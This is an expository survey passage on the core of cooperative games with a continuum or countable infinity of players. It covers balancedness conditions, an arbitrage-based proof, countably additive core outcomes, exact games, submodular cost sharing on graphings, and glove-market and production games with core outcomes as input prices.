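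The previous section described a balanced game with an empty core whose worths were unbounded in both directions. Bartl and Pintér's own example is bounded above, so an upper bound alone does not help. The players are again 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the coalitions are the finite sets and their complements. Let

- v({1}) = 1, and v({1, n}) = 1 + 1/n for n ≥ 2,
- v(T∖K) = −Σ_{n∈K} 1/n for every finite set K, so that v(T) = 0,
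- v(S) = 0 for all other coalitions.

No coalition earns more than 3/2. In a core outcome, player 1 must get at least 1 and the others together at least −1. Since these bounds add up to v(T) = 0, player 1 gets exactly 1. The coalition {1, n} must get at least 1 + 1/n, so each other player n gets at least 1/n. The first n players together therefore get at least 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, so no bounded charge is in the core. The game is still balanced, because the unbounded charge that assigns 1/n to each player n and −Σ_{n∈K} 1/n to each T∖K gives every coalition at least its worth.

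A balanced game with a continuum of players can also have an empty core when the core admits only bounded charges. The axiom of choice implies that there are unbounded charges on the measurable subsets of [0, 1] that assign zero to every null set. If v is such a charge, it is balanced, but its core is empty because the only candidate is v itself, which is unbounded.

For games bounded below, compactness also implies, as Bartl and Pintér show, that if the core is nonempty whenever the grand coalition's value v(T) is raised by any ε > 0, then it is nonempty without the increase. In the quota game with q < 1, raising v(T) to exactly 1/q is therefore enough to make the core nonempty.

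The coalitions also need to form a field. Suppose the players are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only these coalitions can form: player 1 alone, who earns 1; player 1 with any other player n, who together earn 1 + 1/n; everyone except player 1, who earn 0; and the grand coalition, which earns 1. All worths are nonnegative. The game is balanced, since a finite family containing a pair {1, n} with positive weight could not give every player the same total weight. But player 1 must get exactly 1 and each other player n at least 1/n, so again no bounded charge is in the core. Bartl and Pintér therefore use a stronger condition for restricted families. They require that worths can be assigned to the missing coalitions in the smallest field containing the permitted ones so that the enlarged game is both balanced and bounded below.

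### A proof from asset pricing

In November 2026 Cornet and Pintér derived the theorem for games bounded below from a result in finance. That result concerns a market with two dates. A contract x pays x(t) tomorrow if the state of the world is t, and a pricing rule f gives its price f(x) today. The holder pays if x(t) is negative, and the buyer receives money if f(x) is negative. Prices need not be linear because, for example, transaction costs may make a trader pay more for a contract than she would receive for selling it.

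An arbitrage consists of contracts x₁, …, x_K and amounts θₖ ≥ 0 with Σ θₖxₖ = 0 and Σ θₖf(xₖ) < 0. The payoffs cancel in every state, but the trader receives money today.

| Game | Market |
|---|---|
| player | state of the world tomorrow |
| coalition A | contract that pays 1 if the state is in A |
| grand coalition T | bond that pays 1 in every state |
| worth of A | price of the contract on A |
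| weighted family of coalitions | portfolio |
| charge | linear valuation of contracts |

A linear valuation that fits the market must not exceed any price, whereas a core outcome must be at least as large as every worth. Cornet and Pintér therefore use the dual game

w(A) = v(T) − v(T∖A),

which is the amount that A adds by joining last. A charge λ with total v(T) satisfies λ(T∖A) ≥ v(T∖A) exactly when λ(A) ≤ w(A). So the core of v consists of the charges that have total w(T) and never exceed w, and these form what is called the anti-core of w. Likewise, v is balanced exactly when w is anti-balanced, meaning that Σ θₖw(Aₖ) ≥ w(T) whenever θₖ ≥ 0 and Σ θₖχ_{Aₖ} = χ_T. In market terms, nobody can assemble the bond from smaller contracts for less than its price.

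In the quota game with q = 0.9, w(A) = 0 for every A of measure at most 0.1, so the contracts on the ten slices are free. A trader can collect all ten, which together pay exactly what the bond pays, and sell a bond for 1. This is an arbitrage, so the core is empty.

So far only contracts that pay 0 or 1 have a price. To price the others, the proof uses the Choquet extension of w. If x takes the values x₁ < … < xₘ, its price is

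ŵ(x) = x₁w(T) + Σ_{i≥2} (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) w({t : x(t) ≥ xᵢ}).

This treats x as a stack of layers and prices each layer separately. In the club game, where w(A) = 1 − (1 − μ(A))², a contract that pays 1 on [0, 1/2] and 3 on the rest consists of one bond, which costs 1, and two contracts that each pay 1 on (1/2, 1] and cost 3/4. Its price is therefore 2.5. Its value is 2 under the core outcome with equal payments and 2.5 under the one with density 2t.

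If w is anti-balanced, these prices allow no arbitrage. Suppose that Σ θₖxₖ = 0, and cut each xₖ into layers. The bottom layer is a multiple of χ_T, possibly negative, and each higher layer is a coalition with a positive weight. Since everything adds up to zero, the higher layers add up to bχ_T for some b ≥ 0, and the bottom layers to −bχ_T. By anti-balancedness, the higher layers have a total price of at least b·w(T). The bottom layers have a total price of −b·w(T), so the overall price is at least 0.

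The proof now needs a linear valuation that never exceeds the prices. Cornet's pricing theorem provides one if there is no arbitrage and prices are bounded above for contracts with small enough payoffs. Since v is bounded below, w is bounded above, and the second condition follows. If w never exceeds M ≥ 0, then ŵ(x) is at most (|w(T)| + 2M) times the largest absolute value of x.

To prove the pricing theorem, Cornet defines c(x) as the lowest cost at which a trader can assemble x from other contracts. Without arbitrage, c(x) is finite, because otherwise a trader could assemble x at an arbitrarily low cost and sell it for a profit. The function c is also continuous, and c(x + y) ≤ c(x) + c(y), since a trader can assemble x and y separately. A standard theorem of convex analysis then gives a continuous linear function that never exceeds c, and so never exceeds the prices.

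Let λ(A) be the value that this linear function assigns to the contract on A. Then λ is a bounded charge with λ(A) ≤ w(A) for every A. A contract that pays −1 in every state has price −w(T), so −λ(T) ≤ −w(T). Together with λ(T) ≤ w(T), this gives λ(T) = w(T) = v(T), and λ is in the core of v.

The cheapest way to assemble a contract plays the same role here as the most productive work schedule p does in Schmeidler's proof. The finance proof therefore uses the same kind of separation argument and is no more elementary. It is more general than Cornet's earlier derivation, which required v to have bounded variation and the coalitions to form a σ-algebra. Cornet and Pintér need neither assumption because they work only with contracts that take finitely many values.

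Results from game theory have also been applied in finance. Bastianello, Chateauneuf and Cornet (2022), in *Put-Call Parities, absence of arbitrage opportunities and non-linear pricing rules*, used Schmeidler's theorem to show that a Choquet pricing rule without arbitrage has a linear valuation below it. Cornet and Pintér likewise use the balanced game with worths bounded above but not below to show that the pricing theorem fails without its bound on prices.

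## When core payoffs can be assigned to individual players

Schmeidler's existence theorem produces a charge, which can include money that no player receives. The standard example is the unanimity game on [0, 1]. Let μ be length, and let v(S) = 1 if μ(S) = 1 and v(S) = 0 otherwise, so a coalition earns something only if it includes almost every player. This is the quota game with q = 1, whose core contains every outcome with a nonnegative density.

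One of these is μ, which pays everybody equally. Others have density n on (0, 1/n) and 0 elsewhere, so as n grows, the money goes to a smaller and smaller set of players near 0. Marinacci and Montrucchio show that the core of a bounded game is compact in the sense of the previous section, so these outcomes accumulate at some charge θ in the core. For any fixed k, every outcome with n ≥ k pays 1 to the players in (0, 1/k), so θ does too. As with the charge in the first section that pays only players near 0, we can't identify any individual player who receives the money under θ.

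### Continuity at the grand coalition

In the unanimity game, the coalitions {0} ∪ [1/n, 1] grow with n and their union includes everyone, yet each of them earns nothing. Schmeidler proved that without such a jump, outcomes like θ cannot be in the core. Suppose v is nonnegative and continuous at T, meaning that v(Aₙ) tends to v(T) whenever coalitions A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ … have union T. Then every charge λ in the core is countably additive.

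To prove this, note first that λ ≥ v ≥ 0, so

v(Aₙ) ≤ λ(Aₙ) ≤ λ(T) = v(T).

So λ(Aₙ) tends to λ(T). Now let B₁, B₂, … be disjoint coalitions with union B, and let Aₙ = (T∖B) ∪ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ. The coalitions Aₙ increase to T, so λ(T∖B) + λ(B₁) + … + λ(Bₙ) tends to λ(T). Subtracting λ(T∖B) gives λ(B₁) + λ(B₂) + … = λ(B).

The club game, with v(S) = μ(S)², is continuous at T, so its core contains only measures.

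If some coalitions have negative worth, λ(Aₙ) may exceed λ(T), and continuity at T is no longer enough. For example, suppose every coalition of positive measure must pay a fee of 1, so v(S) = −1, while null coalitions pay nothing. This game is continuous at T, but its core contains −θ, which charges the whole fee to players near 0. Marinacci and Montrucchio show that the conclusion holds for games of any sign if v is also continuous at the empty coalition, that is, if v(Cₙ) tends to 0 whenever the coalitions Cₙ decrease to ∅. The example fails this condition because the coalitions (0, 1/n) decrease to ∅ but each has worth −1.

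Continuity at T is sufficient but not necessary. In another of their examples, a coalition earns its size μ(S) up to a maximum of 1/2, except that coalitions of size 1 earn 1. The worth jumps from 1/2 to 1 when the coalition's size reaches 1, but the only core outcome is still μ. To see this, let λ be any core outcome. We can cut any coalition S into parts of size at most 1/2, and each part must get at least its size, so λ(S) ≥ μ(S) for every S. Since λ(T) = μ(T) = 1, λ = μ.

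Schmeidler gave a weaker condition that covers this example. Write p(A) for p(χ_A) from his existence proof, the most A can earn by working part-time. Every core charge satisfies λ(A) ≥ p(A), so the proof above still works if p(Aₙ), rather than v(Aₙ), tends to v(T). In the example, p = μ. Schmeidler left open whether this condition is also necessary for every core outcome to be countably additive.

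It isn't. Say that a coalition reaches 0 if it has a positive measure of members in every interval (0, ε), and let v(S) = μ(S) if S reaches 0 and v(S) = 0 otherwise. If S and T∖S both reach 0, they must get at least μ(S) and μ(T∖S). These add up to v(T) = 1, so λ(S) = μ(S). If a coalition F does not reach 0, we can choose S disjoint from F so that S reaches 0 and so does the complement of S ∪ F. Then

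λ(F) = λ(S ∪ F) − λ(S) = μ(S ∪ F) − μ(S) = μ(F).

Any remaining coalition is the complement of one like F, so μ is the only outcome in the core. But the members of {0} ∪ [1/n, 1] can earn nothing among themselves, so p is 0 for all of these coalitions and does not tend to 1.

### From measures to densities

A countably additive outcome can still give a lump sum to one player, as in the earlier game where player 1/2 was indispensable. For the outcome to have a density, null sets must also receive nothing. For nonnegative games, the earlier argument shows that it is enough to have v(T∖A) = v(T) for every null set A. In the other direction, Schmeidler notes that if a core outcome gives null sets nothing, then v(A) = 0 for every null set A.

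When every core outcome meets both conditions, each has a density by the Radon–Nikodym theorem, so the core is a set of functions on the player space.

Aumann and Shapley obtain both properties from one condition, which allows negative worths. Suppose that whenever μ(Aₙ) tends to 0,

v(Aₙ) → 0 and v(T∖Aₙ) → v(T).

Suppose that whenever μ(Aₙ) tends to 0, v(Aₙ) tends to 0 and v(T∖Aₙ) tends to v(T). Then λ(Aₙ) tends to 0 for every λ in the core, because it lies between v(Aₙ) and v(T) − v(T∖Aₙ). Taking every Aₙ equal to the same null set A gives λ(A) = 0. For disjoint coalitions B₁, B₂, …, taking Aₙ to be the union of all those after Bₙ shows that λ is countably additive. If μ is atomless, so is every core outcome. The condition holds, for instance, whenever v(S) = f(μ(S)) with f(0) = 0 and f continuous at 0 and at 1.

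### Games with at least one measure in the core

The core of the unanimity game contains measures as well as charges like θ. One measure is enough for many purposes, and Schmeidler also asked for a necessary and sufficient condition for the core to contain one.

Yakar Kannai showed in 1969 that balancedness does not guarantee a countably additive outcome in the core. Marinacci and Montrucchio reproduce his example, in which the players are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a coalition earns 1 if it leaves out only finitely many players and 0 otherwise. The core is nonempty, but every outcome in it gives each player 0, as in the previous section's game where a coalition may omit at most one player. A countably additive outcome in the core would therefore have total 0 instead of 1.

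Kannai also found a necessary and sufficient condition for nonnegative games. *The sigma-core of a cooperative game* (1992) derives another from results on Choquet's capacities, which are monotone set functions with certain continuity properties. Bartl and Pintér's condition is closer to ordinary balancedness and does not require nonnegative worths.

Bartl and Pintér change the ordinary test in two ways. They allow a sequence of lists of coalitions that uses up everyone's time only in the limit, and they allow the grand coalition's weight to be negative. (In general they need nets, which are like sequences but may have a larger index set.) Let wᵢ(S) be the weight of S in list i, and suppose that

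Σ_S wᵢ(S)λ(S) → λ(T) for every bounded measure λ, and Σ_S wᵢ(S)v(S) → z.

The core contains a bounded measure if and only if z ≤ v(T) in every such case. If a measure λ is in the core, then Σ wᵢ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ wᵢ(S)λ(S), because only T can have a negative weight and v(T) = λ(T). Taking limits gives z ≤ v(T). The converse follows from a duality theorem for infinite linear programs.

The game where a coalition may omit at most one player has no measure in its core either, and it shows why the negative weight matters. In list i, each of the coalitions T∖{1}, …, T∖{i} has weight 1, and T has weight −(i − 2). Each of the first i players has total weight (i − 1) − (i − 2) = 1. Each later player has total weight 2, but under any measure the set of later players has a value that tends to 0 as i grows, so the condition on time holds in the limit. The total worth of every list is i − (i − 2) = 2, which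 exceeds v(T) = 1.

Bartl and Pintér prove that with nonnegative weights, z can never exceed 1 in this game. If k + 1 players each receive 1/k, every winning coalition gets at least 1 and the total is 1 + 1/k. Measures can therefore satisfy all coalitions with a total as close to 1 as we like, but not exactly 1, so z cannot exceed 1. Nonnegative weights determine only the greatest lower bound of these totals. For bounded charges, compactness guarantees that some charge attains this bound, but bounded sets of measures need not be compact in the same sense.

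Their theorem also covers stronger kinds of additivity. For an infinite cardinal κ, a charge is κ-additive if its values tend to 0 along every shrinking family of at most κ coalitions with no common member. When κ is countable, this is countable additivity. The κ-core is the set of bounded κ-additive charges in the core. It is nonempty exactly when the game is κ-balanced, meaning that it satisfies the condition above with "κ-additive charge" in place of "measure".

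Requiring κ-additivity for larger cardinals κ is less useful with a continuum of players. If we remove larger and larger finite sets from [0, 1], the remaining coalitions have no common member, but they all have length 1. So length is not κ-additive when κ is at least the cardinality of [0, 1]. The same argument rules out κ-additivity for every charge that has a nonzero total and assigns zero to each single player.

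### Exact games

In the example where worth stays at 1/2 for sizes between 1/2 and 1, a coalition of size 3/4 has worth 1/2 but gets 3/4 in the only core outcome, so its worth is a poor guide to its payoff. Schmeidler's *Cores of exact games. I* (1972) deals with exact games, which have no such gaps. A game is exact if, for every coalition S, some core outcome gives S exactly v(S).

The club game is exact. If we rank the players from 0 to 1 with the members of a coalition S first, and let each player's density be twice their rank, S gets exactly μ(S)². The unanimity game is exact too, because a coalition that leaves out a positive measure of players gets 0 if all the money goes to the players it leaves out. More generally, convex games are exact.

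For a nonnegative exact game on a σ-algebra, continuity at T is necessary as well as sufficient for every core outcome to be a measure. Suppose every core outcome is a measure, and let Aₙ increase to T. Then λ(Aₙ) increases to v(T) for each λ in the core. By Dini's theorem, continuous functions that increase to a continuous limit on a compact set converge uniformly. The core is compact, so the smallest payment to Aₙ in the core also tends to v(T). Because the game is exact, that smallest payment is v(Aₙ), so v is continuous at T.

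This also gives a condition for games that are not exact. For a nonnegative balanced game v, let e(S) be the smallest payment to S in any core outcome. The game e is exact and has the same core as v, so every core outcome is a measure if and only if e is continuous at T. In the game about coalitions that reach 0, e = μ, which is continuous, although p is not.

Schmeidler's theorem also limits how far core payoffs can concentrate on small groups. In the version that Marinacci and Montrucchio prove, which allows negative worths, an exact game that is continuous at T and ∅ has a single finite measure ν with the following property. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if ν(S) < δ, then every core outcome assigns S less than ε in absolute value. All core outcomes therefore have densities with respect to ν. If v is nonnegative, ν can be chosen from the core. So when a model does not specify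 a measure on the players, the game determines a suitable one.

In the club game, μ can serve as ν. A core outcome pays S at most

v(T) − v(T∖S) = 1 − (1 − μ(S))² ≤ 2μ(S),

so no core density exceeds 2, except on a null set. In the unanimity game there is no such bound, since the density can be n on (0, 1/n) for any n.

The core densities of a continuous exact game also form a weakly compact set. Every sequence of them has a subsequence along which each coalition's payoff converges, and the limits are the coalitions' payoffs under a single core density. A game is nonatomic if every coalition that matters can be split into two that matter. A continuous exact game is nonatomic if and only if all its core outcomes are nonatomic measures.

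Without continuity, the measures in the core need not form a compact set. *Lusin and pseudo-Lusin theorems for monotone measures* (2026) corrects a published lemma whose proof assumed that a limit of core measures is countably additive. The counterexample is the unanimity game with players 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, its core contains the measure that assigns the whole payoff to player n, and these measures have no countably additive limit as n grows.

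Schmeidler also conjectured that an exact game has at least one measure in its core if it is monotone, has v(T) = 1 and is continuous at ∅. Continuity at ∅ is necessary, because a measure λ in the core satisfies 0 ≤ v(Cₙ) ≤ λ(Cₙ) → 0 whenever Cₙ decreases to ∅. It is not sufficient without exactness. In the game where a coalition may omit at most one player, coalitions that decrease to ∅ eventually omit two players and earn 0, yet the core contains no measure.

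Chateauneuf, Delbaen and Ventura (2024), in *A solution to a conjecture of David Schmeidler*, disproved the conjecture. When the players are 1, 2, 3, …, it holds for convex games but fails for exact games. On a large class of topological spaces, it fails even for convex games.

Topological assumptions can restore countable additivity. *On balanced capacities* (2021) considers monotone games on compact spaces, with a continuity condition on closed coalitions, and proves that the core contains a probability measure exactly when the game is balanced. In *On exact capacities*, Radul (2026) describes the exact games in this setting as envelopes of closed convex sets of probability measures. These results do not guarantee that the measures have densities. For example, on [0, 1], the integrals of continuous functions against the outcomes with density n on (0, 1/n) converge to their integrals against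 the measure that assigns everything to player 0. This limit measure is countably additive, but it assigns the whole payoff to a null player.

### Cost sharing and graph limits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Points of Base Polytope of Submodular Set Functions*, describe the core of a class of nonatomic games with the inequality reversed. For them, an outcome γ is in the core of a game φ if γ(T) = φ(T) and

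γ(S) ≤ φ(S) for every coalition S.

This makes sense if φ(S) is a cost and γ(S) is what S has to pay. A coalition then objects if it would pay less on its own. The γ to which no coalition objects form the anti-core of the previous section, so each is in the ordinary core of the game v(S) = φ(T) − φ(T∖S).

The assumptions are that φ is nonatomic, increases as coalitions grow, never exceeds some finite measure, and is subadditive, so disjoint coalitions never pay more by joining forces. Every core outcome γ is then a measure, because 0 ≤ γ(S) ≤ φ(S) and φ(S) tends to 0 as S decreases to ∅.

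Let M(S) be the supremum of φ(S₁) + … + φ(Sₖ) over all divisions of S into finitely many parts. This is the most that the members of S could pay in total if they split into separate groups. Then M is a measure, and every core outcome γ satisfies γ(S) = Σγ(Sᵢ) ≤ Σφ(Sᵢ) ≤ M(S), so γ has a density with respect to M that lies between 0 and 1. If the density takes only the values 0 and 1, each player pays either the full rate or nothing, and γ is an extreme point of the core, meaning it is not the midpoint of two other core outcomes.

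Chen and colleagues show that every extreme point of the core has a density that takes only the values 0 and 1 if and only if the following condition holds for every finite list of linear functions of the outcome. When we maximise the first function over the core, then the next over the outcomes that remain, and so on, at least one of the outcomes left at the end has such a density.

For example, suppose a service costs 2 per unit of population, up to a total cost of 1, so that φ(S) = min(2μ(S), 1). Small groups never reach the maximum, so M = 2μ. The core consists of all densities with respect to μ that lie between 0 and 2 and have total 1. At an extreme point, half the population pays at rate 2 and the other half pays nothing. If a positive measure of players paid at rates strictly between 0 and 2, we could shift a little of the cost among them in either direction and stay in the core.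 The original allocation would then be the midpoint of two others, so it would not be extreme.

The cost function φ(S) = 1 − (1 − μ(S))², which corresponds to the club game, also has M = 2μ. If half the population paid at rate 2, it would pay 1 in total, but on its own it would pay only 3/4. So no such outcome is in the core, and the condition fails.

The result came out of work on graphs. In a finite graph, let the players be the edges, and let φ(F) be the largest number of edges in F that contain no cycle. In a triangle, φ is 1 for a single edge and 2 for any two edges or all three. The extreme points of the core assign 1 to two of the edges and 0 to the third, so each corresponds to a spanning tree. Chen and colleagues use their theorem to extend this to graphings, which are limits of finite graphs and can have a continuum of vertices, each with a bounded number of edges. There the extreme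 points correspond to spanning forests that can be broken into finite pieces by removing an arbitrarily small set of edges. This answered a question that László Lovász and three co-authors had raised.

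## Computing the core when worth depends on a few measures

In many economic games, a coalition's worth depends only on a few totals, such as how much land, grain and labour its members own. Let μ₁, …, μₙ be atomless measures, where μᵢ(S) is the amount of input i that S owns, and let f(x₁, …, xₙ) be the output from amounts x₁, …, xₙ. The worth function is then

v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S)),

or v = f∘μ for short. Here μ stands for the whole list of measures, and μ(S) for the list of amounts that S owns. Hart and Neyman (1988), in *Values of non-atomic vector measure games*, give this production model as one source of what they call vector measure games. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, treats such a game as the limit of finite games in which each player brings a small bundle of inputs and a coalition earns f of its pooled bundle.

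The club and quota games are vector measure games with a single measure. Their functions f are not concave, and when f is concave the core is much easier to find. Concavity means that

f(ax + (1 − a)y) ≥ af(x) + (1 − a)f(y) for 0 ≤ a ≤ 1,

which is a form of diminishing returns. We also assume that f is never negative and that f(0) = 0.

### Worths for ideal coalitions

An ideal coalition is a measurable function h from T to [0, 1], where h(t) is the fraction of player t that takes part. It contributes μᵢ(h) = ∫ h dμᵢ of input i. If every player takes part half-time, h is 1/2 everywhere and the coalition contributes half of the total of each input.

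The game already determines what such a coalition earns, whereas in a finite game we would have to decide this. By Lyapunov's theorem, some ordinary coalition S satisfies μ(S) = μ(h), so the natural worth of h is f(μ(h)) = f(μ(S)) = v(S), which we write as v̄(h). This does not require f to be continuous.

Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1999) extend the idea to games that finitely many measures describe only approximately. They require that for every ε > 0 there is a finite list of atomless measures such that any two coalitions with the same value under every measure on the list differ in worth by less than ε. One example is a sum of infinitely many production games whose outputs are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If we keep only the first k games, the error is at most 1/2ᵏ.

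To find v̄(h) in such a game, choose coalitions S₁, S₂, … so that Sₖ matches h on all the measures needed for errors of 1, 1/2, …, 1/k. Every later coalition's worth differs from v(Sₖ) by less than 1/k, so the worths converge, and v̄(h) is their limit. The condition, called uniform continuity in the DNA-topology (D for "discrete", NA for "nonatomic"), applies only to coalitions with exactly equal amounts, so f can jump. Aumann and Shapley's extension uses the stronger condition that coalitions with nearly equal amounts have nearly equal worths.

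The theorem below also requires v to be continuous at T. For v = f∘μ, this holds if f is continuous at μ(T). Every core outcome is then an atomless measure, as in the previous section.

### Testing whether the core is empty

Suppose f is concave on the range of μ and continuous at μ(T). Einy and colleagues proved that the core of f∘μ is nonempty if and only if

f(aμ(T)) = a·f(μ(T)) for 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

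The condition is that f is homogeneous of degree one along the diagonal, the line segment from 0 to μ(T), so a cross-section of the population with a fraction a of every input must earn exactly a fraction a of the total worth. For the more general games above, the condition is that v̄ is concave and v̄(aχ_T) = a·v(T).

Since f(0) = 0, concavity already implies that f(aμ(T)) is at least a·f(μ(T)). To show that it is never larger, we need to check only a = 1/2, because a concave function on a line segment that meets the chord between its endpoints at the midpoint equals the chord everywhere. So the core is nonempty exactly when two halves of the population, each with half of every input, earn no more in total apart than together.

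The crowding game √μ₁ from the second section, with μ₁(T) = 1, fails this test, and no subsidy to the grand coalition could fix that. If N equal groups work separately, they earn N·√(1/N) = √N in total, so even if T could earn 100, more than 10,000 groups would together earn more than that. In the quota game, by contrast, raising v(T) to 1/q was enough. With a single measure and a concave f, the core is nonempty only if f is linear on [0, μ₁(T)], in which case v is a measure and the only core outcome. With two or more measures, the diagonal is only a small part of the range, and f can be curved elsewhere.

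To see why the condition is necessary, let λ be in the core. Since λ is an atomless measure, we can add it to the list μ₁, …, μₙ and apply Lyapunov's theorem to all n + 1 measures. Some coalition S therefore owns the fraction a of every input and also receives the fraction a of the total payoff, so

a·f(μ(T)) = aλ(T) = λ(S) ≥ v(S) = f(aμ(T)).

This direction does not use concavity.

For the other direction we need supergradients. Write p·x for p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ. A vector p is a supergradient of f at x₀ if

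f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + p·(x − x₀) for every x in the range of μ.

In other words, the graph of f lies on or below a flat surface that touches it at x₀. A concave function has a supergradient at every point in the relative interior of its domain, that is, away from the domain's edges. Whenever S owns x, its complement owns μ(T) − x, so the range is symmetric about the midpoint μ(T)/2, and the midpoint therefore lies in the relative interior.

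Let p be a supergradient at μ(T)/2, and let c = f(μ(T)). By the diagonal condition, f(μ(T)/2) = c/2. Setting x = 0 in the inequality gives 0 ≤ c/2 − p·μ(T)/2, so p·μ(T) ≤ c. Setting x = μ(T) gives c ≤ c/2 + p·μ(T)/2, so p·μ(T) ≥ c. Hence p·μ(T) = c, and the inequality becomes

f(x) ≤ p·x for every x in the range.

The measure λ(S) = p·μ(S) therefore gives every coalition at least its worth and distributes exactly v(T), so it is in the core. Einy and colleagues use supergradients at points that approach μ(T) and then take a limit, but a supergradient at the midpoint is enough.

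They also derive a test that does not use ideal coalitions. When f is concave, the core is nonempty if and only if v(S) + v(T∖S) ≤ v(T) for every S, because we can choose S to be half the population with half of every input. So it is enough to check divisions into two coalitions instead of every balanced family. The majority game of the first section satisfies this inequality and still has an empty core, which is possible because its f jumps up at 1/2 and so is not concave.

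### Core outcomes as input prices

The outcome λ = p·μ has a simple economic meaning. If pᵢ is the price of input i, each coalition receives the market value of what it owns. The equation p·μ(T) = f(μ(T)) means that these payments use up the output exactly, and f(x) ≤ p·x means that no group can make a profit by producing alone. Einy and colleagues show that, when f is concave and continuous at μ(T), the core contains nothing else:

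core of f∘μ = { p·μ : p is a supergradient of f at μ(T) and p·μ(T) = f(μ(T)) }.

We have seen that such outcomes are in the core, and we now show that every core outcome λ comes from prices. Suppose coalitions A and B own the same amounts of every input, but λ gives A more. Consider the ideal coalition in which players only in B take part full-time, players only in A do not take part, and everyone else takes part half-time. Because A and B own the same inputs, this coalition has half of every input and can earn at least v(T)/2, but λ gives it less than λ(T)/2. By Lyapunov's theorem, some ordinary coalition has the same inputs and the same payoff under λ, so it can block λ.

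So coalitions with equal inputs receive equal payments. The same argument applies to weighted combinations of coalitions. If their inputs cancel, so do their payments. By linear algebra, λ is therefore a linear combination p₁μ₁ + … + pₙμₙ. Einy and colleagues instead cite a 1981 result by Louis Billera and Joseph Raanan for this step. In the working-paper version, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1997) first find, for each coalition S, a price vector p that may depend on S, with λ(S) ≤ p·μ(S). A minimax theorem then gives a single p that works for all coalitions, and since both sides have the same total, λ = p·μ.

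Because total payments must equal v(T), the core has at most n − 1 dimensions. The club game and the unanimity game have functions f that are not concave, and their cores contain infinitely many independent densities. Hart and Neyman show that the value, another way of dividing v(T), need not come from input prices even in markets.

The point μ(T) lies on the boundary of the range of μ, because no coalition owns more than everything. This makes the core harder to calculate, since f may have many supergradients there. Usually f is also defined for bundles that no coalition owns. Einy and colleagues prove that if f is concave and never decreases when we add inputs, we can use supergradients on the whole set of nonnegative bundles and still obtain the same core. If f is also differentiable at μ(T), the only candidate is the gradient ∇f(μ(T)), which lists the marginal products. The core is then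 nonempty exactly when paying each input its marginal product uses up the whole output, and in that case it contains only that outcome.

Take v = √(μ₁μ₂), with one unit of each input in total. The partial derivatives of √(xy) at (1, 1) are both 1/2, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 = f(1, 1), so the only core outcome is

λ = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

A coalition with 0.3 of the first input and 0.6 of the second can earn √0.18 ≈ 0.42 alone but receives 0.45. No coalition can do better alone, because √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2. If the total of the second input were 4 instead of 1, output would be 2, and the prices would be 1 and 1/4. The owners of each input would together still earn half of the output. For √μ₁, the marginal product at μ₁(T) = 1 is 1/2. Paying players at that rate would distribute only half of the output, so the core is again empty by the same test.

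Marginal products can also determine the core when f is not concave. In an example from Einy and colleagues, there is one measure with total 1, and f(x) is 3x² up to x = 1/2 and −x² + 4x − 1 after that. The total output is 2. A coalition of small size a can receive at most what the others would lose without it, which is

2 − f(1 − a) = 2a + a².

A small group therefore gets at most about 2 per unit. Since the average must be 2, everybody gets exactly 2. This outcome is in the core because f(x) ≤ 2x for every x. Yet the diagonal condition fails, since half the population earns 0.75 instead of 1. Without concavity, a nonempty core requires only that f(aμ(T)) never exceed a·f(μ(T)).

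### Glove markets

Suppose some people own left gloves, others own right gloves, and only a pair is worth anything. A coalition with x left gloves and y right gloves earns min(x, y). This function is concave, and halving both amounts halves the output, so the core is nonempty. But min(x, y) has a kink where x = y, so the prices may not be unique.

Let there be one unit of each kind of glove. Prices p₁ and p₂ must satisfy p₁ + p₂ = 1 to distribute the total output. Neither can be negative, because a coalition that owns only one kind of glove can earn 0. These conditions are enough, since a weighted average of x and y is never less than the smaller of them. The core is therefore

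{ αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 }.

The core does not determine how the two sides share the gains. At α = 1/2 each side gets half, and at α = 1 the owners of left gloves get everything.

Now suppose there are 2 units of right gloves and still 1 unit of left gloves. Output is 1, so p₁ + 2p₂ = 1. But all the left gloves and half of the right gloves also produce 1, so p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1. Subtracting gives p₂ ≤ 0, and since p₂ cannot be negative, p₂ = 0 and p₁ = 1. The only core outcome is μ₁, which gives all the output to the owners of the scarce left gloves.

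Any surplus, however small, shrinks the core from a whole segment to one of its endpoints. With 1.01 units of right gloves, the same argument gives p₂ = 0, although only about 1% of the right gloves are superfluous. More generally, Billera and Raanan proved that if a product needs equal amounts of m goods, the core of min(μ₁, …, μₘ) consists of all mixtures of the measures with the smallest total. This holds even if the same people own several of the goods.

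*The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games* (Apartsin and Holzman, 2003) shows that the core of a finite glove market can differ from that of a continuum market. If one trader owns one left glove and another owns both right gloves, neither can earn anything alone, so the core contains every division of 1 between them, even though one right glove is surplus. If instead three traders own one glove each, the owner of the left glove gets everything, as in the continuum. Apartsin and Holzman prove that whenever each trader owns one unit of one good, the finite core consists of the mixtures in Billera and Raanan's result. The difference in these markets therefore depends on whether coalitions can divide the goods finely enough, not on whether there are many traders.

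Another of their examples shows how this can fail when traders own bundles. One unit of output needs one each of six parts. Three traders each own a different pair from parts 1, 2 and 3, and three others each own a different pair from parts 4, 5 and 6. There are two of every part, so total output is 2. The core contains the payoff list (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which no nonnegative prices could produce. If the last two traders receive 0, parts 4, 5 and 6 must all be free, but the fourth trader owns two of them and receives 1/2.

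If we replace each trader with a continuum of traders who together have the same holdings and the same total payoff, this outcome is no longer in the core. Half of each of the first three groups, together with all of the last two groups, have at least one of every part. They can earn 1 but receive only 3/4. The finite game has no such coalition because it would have to include half of each of the first three traders.

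### Exchange economies

Einy and colleagues also apply their theorem to markets in which traders redistribute goods and can make side payments in utility. Suppose first that all traders have the same continuous, concave and nondecreasing utility function u, and that doubling all the goods doubles u. A coalition does best by giving each member goods in the same proportions as the coalition's total endowment. Its worth is u of that endowment, so v = u∘μ, where μᵢ(S) is the amount of good i that S owns. Every supergradient of u at the whole market's endowment is a vector of competitive prices, and the core consists of the corresponding competitive payoffs.

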